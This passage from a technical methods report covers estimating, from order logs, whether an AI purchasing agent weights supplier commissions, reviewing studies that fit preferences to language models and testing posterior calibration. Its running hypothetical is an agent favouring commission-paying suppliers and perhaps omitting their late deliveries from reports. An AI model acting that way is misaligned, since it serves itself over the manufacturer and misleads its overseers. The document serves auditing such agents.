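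The next table gives the commission-paying supplier's share of orders at a gap of 1 under four of the explanations in this section, assuming the agent believes what the manufacturer tells it.

| Explanation | Ordinary week | Agent learns that suppliers are equally reliable | Last order before the factory closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values the commission | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Believes that higher commissions mean better reliability | 73% | 50% | 73% |
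| Values being a current customer | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| Dislikes the commission but tends to choose what it values less | 73% | 73% | 73% |

Ordinary logs contain only the data in the first column. At these shares, about 20 orders under each of the other two conditions would usually distinguish the second and third explanations from the first, but no number of additional orders would distinguish the fourth from the first.

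## How well fitted preferences describe language models

An estimator returns weights for any log, including the log of an agent with no stable preferences. The weights are useful only if they predict choices that weren't used to fit them and stay about the same when irrelevant details change. Researchers have tested both conditions on language models, but they fitted the weights by maximum likelihood, MCMC, least squares or IRL, not NPE. In all the studies below, the researchers set the tasks and had the models produce the choices or texts, so none used logs from real deployment.

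### Medical decisions with beliefs measured separately

An agent's beliefs can be mistaken for its values, so *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured the beliefs separately. In one conversation, a model read a description of a patient and gave the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In another, it read the same description and diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. Two of the four tasks, on heart disease and diabetes, used real patient data. The other two, on fever and crying in infants, used probability models specified by clinicians. The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

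They assumed that a model has a cost for a false positive, a cost for a false negative and a cost for deferring. If the model believes that the condition is present with probability p, the expected costs of its options are:

- diagnose: (1 − p) × false-positive cost
- rule out: p × false-negative cost
- defer: deferral cost

With costs of 1, 3 and 0.5, for example, ruling the condition out has the lowest expected cost when p is below 0.17, deferring when p is between 0.17 and 0.5, and diagnosing the condition when p is above 0.5. Yamin and colleagues combined these expected costs with the logit choice rule and fitted the costs by maximum likelihood. As with any logit model, only the ratios between the costs are meaningful.

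The consistency score is the percentage of cases in which a model took the option with the lowest expected cost, given its stated probability and a set of costs. The table shows scores averaged over the four tasks. The first column of scores uses the costs the model stated, and the others use fitted costs.

| Model | Stated costs | Fitted, ordinary prompt | Fitted, prompt includes the model's own probability | Fitted, prompt includes the true probability | Fitted, prompt requests certain costs |
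|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 77.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% | 73.7% |

The score depends both on how well the costs describe the language model and on how noisy the language model's choices are, so a score below 100% doesn't mean that the logit model is wrong. An agent that follows the logit rule exactly, with w = 1, takes its better option in only 73% of orders when the commission gap is 1.

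A high score can also be easy to get. If an agent always defers, a deferral cost of zero scores 100%, and in some tasks the models deferred almost every time under the ordinary prompt. The wording may have encouraged this, because the prompt asked whether the model could make a decision and didn't mention any penalty for answering no.

The fit is weakest for Llama. On the heart disease task, the fitted costs matched only 49.5% of its decisions, while costs that Llama stated case by case matched 68.0%. Maximum likelihood selects the costs that make the decisions most probable, which aren't always the ones that match the most decisions. Still, a gap this large suggests that three fixed costs and a logit rule describe Llama's decisions poorly.

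Errors in the stated probabilities probably don't explain much. Adding random noise that changed the probabilities by about 10% on average moved the median cost ratio under the ordinary prompt by at most 2.5%, and averaging five answers to the same probability question moved it by less than 2%. These checks cover only random errors, so a model's decisions could still rest on beliefs that differ systematically from the ones it states.

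### Asking a model for its weights, or for different ones

The medical results suggest that the purchasing agent would be unreliable if asked how much weight it gives to commissions, though asking would be much simpler than inferring the weight from its choices. All the models tended to exaggerate how much worse a false negative was than a false positive, compared with the costs fitted to their decisions. In the diabetes task, the fitted costs matched 98.6% of the decisions of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, while its stated costs matched none of them.

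Yamin and colleagues also put specific costs in the prompt and fitted the costs again from the new decisions. The cost ratios usually moved towards the requested values, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to come close, with a shift of 80% to 120% of the requested change. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to fall short, Llama to overshoot, and DeepSeek-R1 to move in the wrong direction.

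The fitted costs were still useful for predicting how much a prompt would help. For each set of requested costs, the researchers calculated how much a model's losses would fall if it adopted those costs and kept its beliefs. The correlation between predicted and actual improvements was 0.56. It rose to 0.91 when they replaced the requested costs with the ones fitted to the new decisions. This increase suggests that the prompts worked mainly by changing the costs, and that most of the error in the forecasts came from models adopting the requested costs imperfectly. The second figure isn't itself a forecast, because it uses the decisions it is meant to predict.

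The effects of prompts that supplied a probability were harder to predict. If such a prompt changed only a model's beliefs, the analyst could predict the improvement by keeping the old costs and substituting the new probability. Predictions made this way had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements, compared with 0.75 when the researchers also refitted the costs. The models acted as if deferring had a higher cost once the prompt contained a probability, even when that probability was the model's own earlier estimate and so added no information about the patient.

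This is a problem for an experiment in the previous section, where the manufacturer tells the agent that both suppliers are equally reliable and checks whether it still prefers the one that pays commissions. If adding reliability figures also changes the weight on commissions, a fall from 73% to 50% would not prove that the preference came from a belief. A better design would include reliability figures in every order and vary only the numbers.

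### Hotel rooms and irrelevant details

Of these studies, *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* by Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) is the closest to the purchasing agent. They gave three language models 240 choices between two hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor, minibar, cancellation terms, access to a club lounge and use of a smartphone. They fitted a logit model and divided each feature's weight by the weight on price to get a willingness to pay in Hong Kong dollars. The estimator for the purchasing agent also expresses its weights as amounts of money.

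The fit was good when the language models had no information about the user. The researchers measured it with a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the attributes don't help explain the choices and 1 if they explain them perfectly. It was 0.63 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They calculated it on the choices used for fitting, so it doesn't show how well the weights predict new ones. When they repeated the fitting with a second set of room pairs, Gemini's valuations were similar, except for the value of a higher floor, while those of GPT-4o and especially Llama were less stable.

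The next table shows how much each model would pay for access to the club lounge. Guests in an earlier study valued it at HK$437.

| Condition | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| No information, rooms in reverse order | 1,529 | 1,473 | 725 |
| User is a student on a tight budget | −190 | 160 | No estimate |
| Same student, with three cheap past choices | 181 | 243 | No estimate |
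| User is on a business trip that the company pays for | 9,746 | 12,730 | 92,562 |

An assistant should spend less for a student than for a business traveller, so differences between these rows don't necessarily mean that the preferences are unstable. Some of the values are meaningless as amounts of money. The price difference between two rooms was never more than HK$1,600, so a value of HK$92,562 mainly shows that price had almost no effect on Gemini's choices. For the student, Llama and GPT-4o chose the cheaper room in more than 95% of cases. The values of six attributes therefore had to be estimated from fewer than 12 exceptions, so a negative value for the lounge is not surprising.

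Gemini always chose the cheaper room for the student, so its logit weights have no finite estimates. When the business traveller's profile included three expensive past choices, Gemini's weight on price turned positive. The estimator for the purchasing agent fixes the price weight at −1, so it would fail in both cases. An ordinary instruction such as "keep costs as low as possible" could be enough to make an agent always choose the cheaper option.

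More worryingly, the fitted values shifted after changes that should make no difference. Cutting the lounge description to a bare statement that the user had access roughly halved the lounge's value for all three models. A longer description of the harbour view nearly doubled the view's value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. Reversing the order of the rooms moved the value of the view from HK$511 to HK$193 for Llama and from HK$116 to HK$365 for GPT-4o, but only from HK$264 to HK$241 for Gemini. The published weights from the original order also imply that being listed first was worth about HK$960 for Llama, nearly twice as much as the view, and about HK$100 for Gemini.

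If suppliers write their own offers, the length of an offer could affect the agent's choices as much as its content does. If suppliers that pay commissions also write longer descriptions, and the log leaves out the text, the estimator will attribute the effect of the text to the commission.

Reusens and colleagues left out four smaller models because the models' choices made no economic sense. Llama 3.2 3B, for instance, always took the first option. The results therefore apply to models that had passed a basic check, and an analyst should run the same check before fitting anything.

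### Weights on honesty and kindness

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied how a speaker chooses what to say about a cake a friend has baked. The cake deserves between one and five stars, and the speaker chooses one of eight comments, such as "amazing" or "not terrible". In the paper's model, which psychologists developed for people, a comment's utility is a weighted sum of how informative it is, how good it makes the friend feel, and how it makes the speaker look. The speaker chooses by the logit rule. The researchers first asked each language model which comments were true of which ratings, then used MCMC to compute a posterior for the weights.

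The fitted weights had a mean squared error of 0.03 on held-out choices, against 0.06 for weights drawn at random from a reasonable prior. The fitted weights therefore carry some information about new choices, but random weights are an easy benchmark to beat. A comparison with a simple table of how often each model made each comment would better test whether the psychological model is needed.

Instructions to be informative or kind moved the fitted weights in the expected direction for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The shifts were larger than those in people given similar instructions. The researchers also trained two open-weight models on different sets of feedback and refitted the preference weights during training. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or training algorithm. An analyst choosing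 a prior for a new agent might therefore learn more from other agents built on the same base model than from agents with similar instructions.

The psychological model works only when the possible comments are known in advance. Murthy and colleagues tried to extend it to open-ended replies but ran into technical problems, including difficulty getting smaller models to generate a suitable range of alternatives. A purchasing agent that chooses from a list of offers fits the method better than one that negotiates by email.

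Fitted weights may also describe something other than the agent's own objective. *XChoice* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave five language models the profiles of 4,307 Americans and had them divide each person's day between work, leisure, sleep and other activities. The researchers fitted the same utility model to the language models' answers and to the time that the real people had reported. For work, the pattern of Claude 3.7's weights was fairly similar to the human one, with a cosine similarity of 0.78 (1 means the same pattern). Qwen 2.5's similarity was negative for all three activities compared. These weights describe what each language model assumes about other people's lives. A purchasing agent may likewise choose an expensive supplier because it predicts that the manufacturer would want it to.

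### Offering preferred outcomes as incentives

So far, the weights have been fitted to the same kind of choice they were supposed to explain. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether preferences fitted to one kind of task carry over to another.

Seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, chose between pairs of outcomes in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different countries, saving different kinds of animals, and adopting different policies. For each language model and domain, a statistical model much like the logit was used to fit a utility to every outcome. The preferences were very coherent, judged by how well these utilities predicted held-out choices. The utilities predicted 94.4% of those choices on average, and at least 88.9% in each of the 28 combinations of language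 model and domain.

The researchers then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, and reports on technical incidents, and to translate texts from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Each model wrote one text for an outcome it had ranked in its top third and another for an outcome in its bottom third. A panel of three other language models compared the two texts without being told which outcome each was written for.

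The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Larger differences in utility didn't raise the win rate, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

Zhou and Ackerman ruled out the possibilities that the models were already writing as well as they could and that the judges couldn't tell good texts from bad ones. Adding a passage about the importance of doing well produced texts that won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2%. By comparison, the top of the interval for preferred outcomes is 53.6%, which is only about an eighth of the passage's effect on the log-odds scale.

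It is less clear that the models don't care about the outcomes. In a structural model, the benefit of extra effort is the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the value of the prize. A language model that doubts the sponsor exists, or doesn't expect its effort to affect the result, would write the same text for any prize. One experiment counts against this explanation, because the models did react to some prizes: when the prize was a harmful cause, their texts won only 40.5% of the time against texts written with no prize. But the researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and a learned aversion to a topic may not depend on expecting to win.

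A utility that predicts 94% of a model's choices between outcomes was almost useless for predicting how well the model would write to bring one of them about. Transfer was better in some tasks in a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, cited by Zhou and Ackerman. Models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Giving advice on donations is much closer to choosing between outcomes than writing an incident report is.

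### Reconstructing the reward used in training

The studies above had no correct answer to compare their weights with. Another group of researchers created one by training language models on a reward they had chosen, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The researchers then tried to recover the reward from the models' outputs.

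In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using rewards from a toxicity classifier. They then used IRL to find a reward function that scored the trained model's outputs above the original model's. In a simple test with sentences that ended in a nice or nasty adjective, the recovered reward identified 90% of the examples it was meant to find. But its rank correlation with the true reward was only 0.40. If there were no ties, that would mean it ordered about 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

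Its success in that test also depended on knowing what to look for. The researchers used non-toxic outputs from the trained model as good examples and toxic outputs from the original model as bad ones. An auditor who didn't already suspect that the training was about toxicity couldn't have sorted the outputs this way.

In the main experiment, the reward recovered from the larger model classified toxic text correctly 88.5% of the time, slightly more often than the reward used in training. That would be useful in a toxicity filter, but accuracy on human labels is the wrong test of whether the recovered reward describes what the model learned, because a perfect reconstruction would have copied the original reward's mistakes.

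In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared the rewards directly. They trained Llama-2-7B on five reward models and reconstructed each one from the model's responses before and after training. For each prompt, a new network received one response from the trained model and four from the original, and learned to pick out the trained model's response. Its picks followed the logit choice rule, with the reconstructed reward as the utility.

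The method has a good theoretical basis. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. With that penalty, the ideal trained model's probability for a response is its original probability multiplied by exp(R/λ), where R is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The change in the log-probability of a response therefore gives its reward, up to the scale λ and a constant for each prompt. The reconstructed reward describes only what training changed, so it would not include a preference that the model already had.

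The reconstructed reward had a rank correlation of between 0.81 and 0.89 with the true reward, and the two rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs. Beigi and colleagues then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the reconstructed reward. GPT-4 preferred the new model's responses to those of the first trained model 46% to 49% of the time, so the two were almost indistinguishable. This is strong evidence that the reconstruction captured what had changed in the model's behaviour, but weaker evidence about the reward itself, because a different reward can produce the same behaviour. In another comparison, a method that imitates the trained model without estimating a separate reward did slightly better, at 49.6% against 48.1%.

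The manufacturer could hardly use this method on its purchasing agent. The method needs many responses from the model before training, which developers rarely provide. The rank correlation was 0.79 with 5,000 pairs of responses and 0.89 with 50,000. The method also produces a large network instead of a few weights. Beigi and colleagues broke the network down into interpretable features, some of which corresponded to padding or needless refusals, but they needed labelled examples of bad behaviour to find the features responsible for it.

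Neither of these methods gives a posterior. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, compute one for a reward that is a weighted sum of features of the text. They too trained a model with a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew the true reward. They use the logit rule for the probability that the trained model's output beats the original's, and put a normal prior on the weights. They report that training the original model on the inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as training it on the true one. The width of the posterior also helped flag prompts unlike those used for fitting.

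To compute the posterior quickly, they approximate it with independent normal distributions, one for each weight. This can hide the ambiguity that a posterior is supposed to show. In the example from the previous section, the agent's orders reveal the sum of the commission weight w and the belief effect k, but not their difference. After 100 orders, the correct 95% interval for w runs from about −0.9 to 1.9. The best approximation with independent normals has a standard deviation of 0.22 instead of 0.72, and its interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.91. That interval excludes both an agent that ignores commissions (w = 0) and one whose preference is entirely for the commission (w = 1).

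More data would make this worse. Bou and colleagues process the data in rounds and treat a shrinking posterior as evidence that the ambiguity is going away. In the example, the approximate posterior would shrink with every round, but the ambiguity would remain. Features taken from a language model often overlap, so such combinations are probably common. A normalising flow avoids the problem because it can represent the correlation between w and k.

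### Predicting orders and predicting other behaviour

The evidence for coherent preferences comes mostly from repeated choices in a fixed format. Zhou and Ackerman's 94.4% result is the clearest case, and it replicates earlier work by Mazeika and colleagues (2025). *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026), a review of research on language models as consumers, also cites evidence that larger and newer models have sharper and more stable preferences. In the hotel study, the newest of the three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also the most stable. None of these studies tested a model from the second half of 2026, so their results may understate how consistent current agents are.

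Most of the contrary evidence comes from changing the prompt format. The same review cites findings that models' economic rationality is highly sensitive to prompt wording, and that nudges affect models more than people. Both sets of results can be true, because a model can apply one consistent rule to a thousand similar prompts and another to a thousand prompts with a different layout. Each log would then give a good fit and a narrow posterior, but the inferred weights would differ.

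If the manufacturer only wants to predict what the purchasing agent will order next week, this is less of a problem, because the agent receives its offers in the same template every week. The manufacturer could test how much the template matters by rewording some offers, listing them in reverse, and checking whether the new estimate of w stays within the original interval.

Conclusions about other behaviour need separate evidence. Suppose w is 1, and the manufacturer worries that the agent also negotiates less hard with the commission-paying supplier, or leaves that supplier's late deliveries out of its monthly report. Both would make sense for an agent that wants commissions, but negotiating and writing reports are different tasks from choosing an offer, and an agent with w = 0 could also go easy on the supplier or omit its late deliveries for some other reason. The manufacturer would have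 to examine the negotiations and reports to find out.

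## Calibration when objectives or tasks differ from the training simulations

Coverage is the share of an estimator's intervals that contain the true value. Coverage measured on simulated logs applies to deployed agents only if their objectives and tasks resemble the simulated ones. If they don't, the intervals can exclude the true value far more often than their nominal level implies, even when the network returns the exact posterior under the training simulations.

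### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, introduced what is now a standard test. For the purchasing agent, simulation-based calibration (SBC) has four steps:

1. Draw a commission weight w from the prior.
2. Simulate a log with that weight.
3. Give the log to the network and take 99 draws from the posterior it returns.
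4. Count how many of the 99 draws are below the true w. This count is the rank.

The analyst repeats these steps for, say, 2,000 logs and plots a histogram of the ranks. If the network returns the exact posterior, the histogram is flat apart from chance variation, because the true weights behind identical simulated logs are draws from the posterior. The true w and the 99 draws therefore come from the same distribution, so the true w is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks.

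If the analyst sorts the ranks into 20 bins, each should hold about 100 logs, and a bin will rarely fall below 75 or rise above 125 by chance. The next table shows how various network errors would change the histogram, assuming normal posteriors.

| Error in the network's posterior | Logs in lowest bin | Logs in highest bin | Shape | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | Flat | 95% |
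| Standard deviation half the correct size | About 400 | About 400 | U | 67% |
| Standard deviation twice the correct size | About 2 | About 2 | Hump | Over 99.9% |
| Mean too low by one standard deviation | About 9 | About 500 | Rising to the right | 83% |

When the posteriors are too narrow (overconfident), the true weight often lies above or below nearly all the draws, so the ranks cluster at both ends. When the draws are too low, the true weight is above most of them, so high ranks are too common.

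Each histogram covers only one quantity. Suppose a network returned the correct posterior for w and the correct posterior for k, the belief effect from the earlier reliability example, but treated the two as independent. It would pass the test for each, but a histogram for w + k would have a hump, because after 100 orders the network's posterior for the sum would be more than four times too wide.

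### Expected coverage and overconfident networks

In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) used a closely related test. They simulated datasets with known parameters, found the smallest region that held a given share of each estimated posterior's probability, and counted how often that region contained the true parameters. This frequency is called the expected coverage. They measured it on seven problems, ranging from a queue model to colliding black holes, with between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations.

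Every method tested, including NPE, its sequential version and ABC, was overconfident on at least one problem. The overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations, but running many didn't guarantee that a method would avoid it. Amortised methods tended to be less overconfident than methods that fit one dataset at a time. Testing them also took much less processor time, about 200 days per method instead of 2,800.

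Hermans and colleagues found that averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently gave higher coverage than a typical single network, though the average could still be overconfident. They also suggest simply reporting whichever region has the desired coverage in the test. For example, if a network's standard deviations were half the correct size, the analyst would report its 99.99% interval as a 95% interval.

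*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) describes balancing, a training penalty that favours posteriors that are too wide over ones that are too narrow. Networks trained with this penalty were often either close to calibrated or underconfident. Delaunoy also used Bayesian neural networks, which account for uncertainty about the network's weights and can work with few simulations.

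*Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (Laplante, Hikida and colleagues, 2026) penalises a network if its loss changes sharply when the simulated parameters or data change slightly. Overconfident networks tend to have such changes because they concentrate too much probability around their training examples. Ordinary NPE was still overconfident on two of four standard problems, even with larger numbers of simulations. Balanced NPE was overconfident on two when simulations were scarce. The new method's only notable failure was slight overconfidence on one problem with 1,024 simulations. In a cosmology application with 900 training simulations, ordinary NPE was severely overconfident and the new method came closest to the stated coverage.

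These methods help when the network has seen too few simulations. They don't help when the simulations describe the wrong agents or tasks.

### Average coverage and individual agents

Both tests average over simulated logs, so errors can cancel out. *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (2026) points out that coverage that is too high for some data can balance coverage that is too low for others. For example, a network could average 95% coverage by having 99% on the four-fifths of logs in which both suppliers get plenty of orders and 79% on the rest.

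An exact posterior has no such errors, but its coverage still varies from agent to agent. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains that Bayesian inference is generally calibrated only on average over the prior, not for any single parameter value.

A simplified version of the purchasing example shows how large the variation can be. Suppose the log provides a single measurement x of the agent's commission weight w, equal to the true w plus normal noise with variance 0.25. For an agent with w near 0, this is about as informative as 16 orders at a commission gap of 1. The prior on w is N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

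The precision of a normal distribution is 1 divided by its variance. The prior has a precision of 1 and the measurement has a precision of 4, so the posterior has a precision of 5, a variance of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.447. The posterior mean is 0.8x because the measurement supplies four-fifths of the precision and the prior mean is 0. The exact 95% interval is 0.8x ± 0.877.

For an agent with weight w, the centre of this interval is too close to zero by 0.2w on average, and varies between logs with a standard deviation of 0.4. The coverage for that agent follows directly:

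| True w | Coverage of the exact 95% interval | Share of simulated agents with a larger w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 50% |
| 1 | 95% | 16% |
| 2 | 88% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 76% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 58% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 38% | 0.00003% |

Coverage averaged over the prior is exactly 95%, and the SBC histogram is flat. But if the manufacturer's agent has w = 4, its 95% interval will miss the true weight 42% of the time. SBC can't detect this because hardly any simulated agents have weights that large.

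### Agents whose objectives differ from the simulated ones

Suppose the software company has tuned its agents to favour commissions, so that the weights of deployed agents follow N(3,1). The analyst didn't know this and trained the network with the prior N(0,1). This is a prior shift, meaning that the distribution of objectives has changed but an agent with a given weight still produces logs in the same way as the simulator.

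Write the measurement as x = w + e, where e is the noise. The difference between the true weight and the centre of the interval is then

w − 0.8x = 0.2w − 0.8e.

For the deployed agents, this difference has a mean of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and a variance of 0.04 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.2. The variance is the same as that of the posterior, so the intervals have the right width, but they are centred 0.6 too low. An interval contains the true weight if the difference is between −0.877 and 0.877. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, the coverage is

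Φ((0.877 − 0.6)/0.447) − Φ((−0.877 − 0.6)/0.447) = Φ(0.62) − Φ(−3.30) = 0.73.

The 95% intervals therefore contain the weights of only 73% of the deployed agents, even though the network has made no error. In nearly all the misses, the agent gives commissions more weight than the interval allows. Averaging over many agents doesn't help, since a firm with fifty such agents would still get an average estimate of about 2.4 instead of 3.

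Longer logs help because they reduce the influence of the prior. With ten times as much data per agent, coverage would rise to 92%.

SBC could reveal this shift, but only if the analyst drew the test weights from the new population. In a similar test on a regression model, Talts and colleagues drew the true coefficients from a prior ten times as wide as the one used for fitting, and the histogram was U-shaped. An analyst who tests the network on the training prior will get a flat histogram whatever the deployed agents are like.

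A real network would add its own errors. Half of the deployed agents would have a measurement above 3, but only about 36 of 10,000 training logs would. About 16% of the deployed agents would have a measurement above 4.1, compared with about one training log, so the network's output there would depend mostly on how it extrapolates. For example, if the output stopped changing once x passed 3, coverage would fall from 73% to about 51%. This error would barely change the result of the overall calibration test, because it affects fewer than 0.4% of the simulated logs.

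In *Trustworthy scientific inference for inverse problems with generative models*, Carzon, Masserano and colleagues (2025) found similar losses of coverage in astronomy. They trained a network to infer the energy and direction of gamma rays from the particle showers the rays create in the atmosphere. The training simulations imitated rays from the Crab Nebula. For new simulated rays from that source, the network's 90% regions contained the true values 86% of the time. Coverage was 81% for rays from a distant galaxy and 73% for a hypothetical dark matter signal. The dark matter signal contained more high-energy rays, which were rare in training, and the network underestimated their energy.

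Carzon and colleagues tested a more extreme shift. They trained a network mainly on giant stars, and its 90% regions almost never contained the true properties of smaller stars like the Sun.

### Reweighting when the new prior is known

An analyst who knows the new prior can correct for a prior shift without retraining. The posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior, so dividing by the old prior and multiplying by the new one gives

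new posterior ∝ old posterior × new prior / old prior.

In the example, the ratio of the priors is exp(3w − 4.5). Multiplying the old posterior by this ratio raises the mean by 0.6 and leaves the variance at 0.2. The corrected interval, 0.6 + 0.8x ± 0.877, contains the weights of 95% of the deployed agents.

In *Spectra*, Zhao, Scherf and colleagues (2026) state two conditions for this formula. The simulator has to stay the same, and the new prior can't include values that the old one ruled out. The estimator designed earlier assumed that the agent expects a regular-customer discount of 0% to 5%, so reweighting its output could not identify an agent that expects 8%.

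The analyst takes draws from the network's posterior and gives each a weight equal to the ratio of the priors. If a few draws have most of the weight, the result is imprecise. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted draws that would be about as informative. In the example, 1,000 weighted draws have an effective sample size of about 165.

Reweighting the training simulations and then retraining would be far less efficient, because so few of the simulated agents resemble the deployed ones. In the example, 10,000 simulations would be worth about one. *labrador* (2026), which describes a tool for analysing gravitational waves, reports a milder form of the same problem. Directly reweighting its training set to the desired prior would have had an efficiency of 0.011, making 10,000 simulations worth 110. The tool reduces this loss of efficiency by making the weights more even.

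The old prior can also give little probability to some regions without the analyst noticing. Khadkikar and Sathyaprakash (2026), in *The Goldilocks Prior*, give an example from the study of neutron stars. Analysts often put flat priors on two combined measures of how easily a pair of stars deforms. But each star's own deformability can't be negative, which removes much of the prior's support for both low and high values of the main measure. Khadkikar and Sathyaprakash warn that reweighting can't fully compensate when the original samples barely cover a region.

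Reweighting also keeps any errors in the network's posterior, so if that posterior is wrong at x = 4, the reweighted one will be too. When the likelihood is available, the importance sampling that Ko and Domke use can correct both problems. But as Dax and colleagues point out, importance sampling can't recover parts of the posterior that the network never samples, and it may need a prohibitive number of samples if the network's approximation is poor.

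Some networks produce draws by diffusion, which gradually removes noise from random numbers. For these networks, Zhao and colleagues' method, Spectra, adjusts each step of the process instead of reweighting the finished draws. The adjustment is exact for some changes of prior, including the one in the example, while the earlier method *PriorGuide* relies on an approximation. On six benchmarks, Spectra stayed accurate under large changes of prior and produced draws 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast as a strengthened version of PriorGuide.

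The correction restores average coverage across the new population, but not coverage for every agent in it. An agent with w = 0 would now be unusual, and its interval would contain the true weight only 76% of the time, down from 97%.

### Intervals that don't depend on the prior

An analyst who doesn't know the new prior can aim for 95% coverage at every value of w. In the simplified example, the interval x ± 0.98 achieves this, because the noise in x has a standard deviation of 0.5 whatever the weight. It is only 12% wider than the interval based on the prior.

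Carzon and colleagues developed a general version of this approach for neural posteriors. It uses examples with known parameters to learn how low the network's posterior density tends to be at each parameter value when that value is true. The adjusted region includes every value whose density is not unusually low by that standard. In the gamma-ray study, the adjusted regions had about 90% coverage for all three sources.

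The examples must cover the whole range of parameters and come from the same process as the real data. For the purchasing agent, the analyst could use simulated logs with weights spread evenly from, say, −6 to 6, if the simulator describes the agent's choices correctly. The result is a confidence region instead of a posterior, so it doesn't give the probability that the agent ignores commissions. It can also be very wide where the log contains little information, as when an agent gives nearly all its orders to one supplier.

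*Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (Choi, 2026) applies reweighting to predictions. It sets the width of prediction intervals from past errors, giving more weight to errors on cases that are common in the new population. This restores the stated coverage on average but, like other reweighting, depends on knowing how the population has changed.

### Tasks that differ from the simulated ones

A change in the agent's tasks can cause a different kind of error. Suppose the analyst trained the network on logs of 100 orders, all with a commission gap of 1. The network's only input is the number of orders that went to the commission-paying supplier. The suppliers then change their rates, so every order in deployment has a gap of 2.

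An agent gives that supplier 73 of the 100 orders. The correct estimate comes from solving

1 / (1 + exp(−2w)) = 0.73,

which gives w = 0.5. The network still interprets the count as if the gap were 1, so it returns a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.22. This estimate is more than two standard deviations too high, and the 95% interval, from 0.52 to 1.38, excludes the true weight.

For agents with w = 0.5, only about 44% of the intervals would contain the true weight. More data makes coverage worse, unlike with a prior shift. With 1,000 orders, the network's estimate would be close to 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.07, and almost no interval would contain 0.5. A check for unusual summaries wouldn't detect the problem either, since 73 out of 100 is an ordinary count in the training simulations.

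The analyst can find this error before deployment by running SBC with the new menus. The true weights of deployed agents are unknown, but their menus are in the log, so the analyst can draw weights from the prior and simulate choices from those menus. In the example, the network's estimates would be too far from zero for both positive and negative weights. The ranks would cluster at both ends of the histogram, so the error would look like overconfidence.

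### Giving the network the menus

The solution is to vary the gaps in training and include them in the network's input. Varying them alone isn't enough, because without them as input the network's posterior would average over the simulated gaps, much as Wei and Jiang's estimator averages over simulated product attributes.

With the menus as input, the target of training becomes

p(w | choices, menus) ∝ p(choices | w, menus) × p(w).

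The formula doesn't include the frequency of each menu, so a change in that frequency (covariate shift) leaves the correct posterior unchanged. For 73 orders out of 100 at a gap of 2, the network should now return a mean of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 0.11. The posterior is narrower than before because choices at a larger gap provide more information about the weight.

The formula assumes that the menus are independent of the agent's weight w. If a platform offered larger commissions when dealing with agents that respond to them, a large gap would be evidence of a high w, and the simulator would have to reproduce that relationship.

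Huang and colleagues show the benefit of training on varied conditions, using a network that combines current and past clinical studies. During training, they varied how much the past patients and outcomes differed from the current ones, and gave the network summaries of those differences. In tests with 100 current patients where only the outcomes had drifted, the network's 95% intervals always contained the true effect, which suggests that they were somewhat too wide, while those from three established methods never contained it. When the outcomes hadn't drifted, the established methods were often more efficient than the network.

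### Extrapolating to unseen tasks

Conditioning on the menus works only where the network has learned how to use them. If the training gaps ranged from 0 to 3, the training loss does not determine the network's output at a gap of 6. An agent that gives 73% of its orders to the commission-paying supplier at that gap has a weight of about 0.17. A network that treated every gap above 3 as 3 would estimate the weight at 0.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.07, which is again more than two standard deviations too high.

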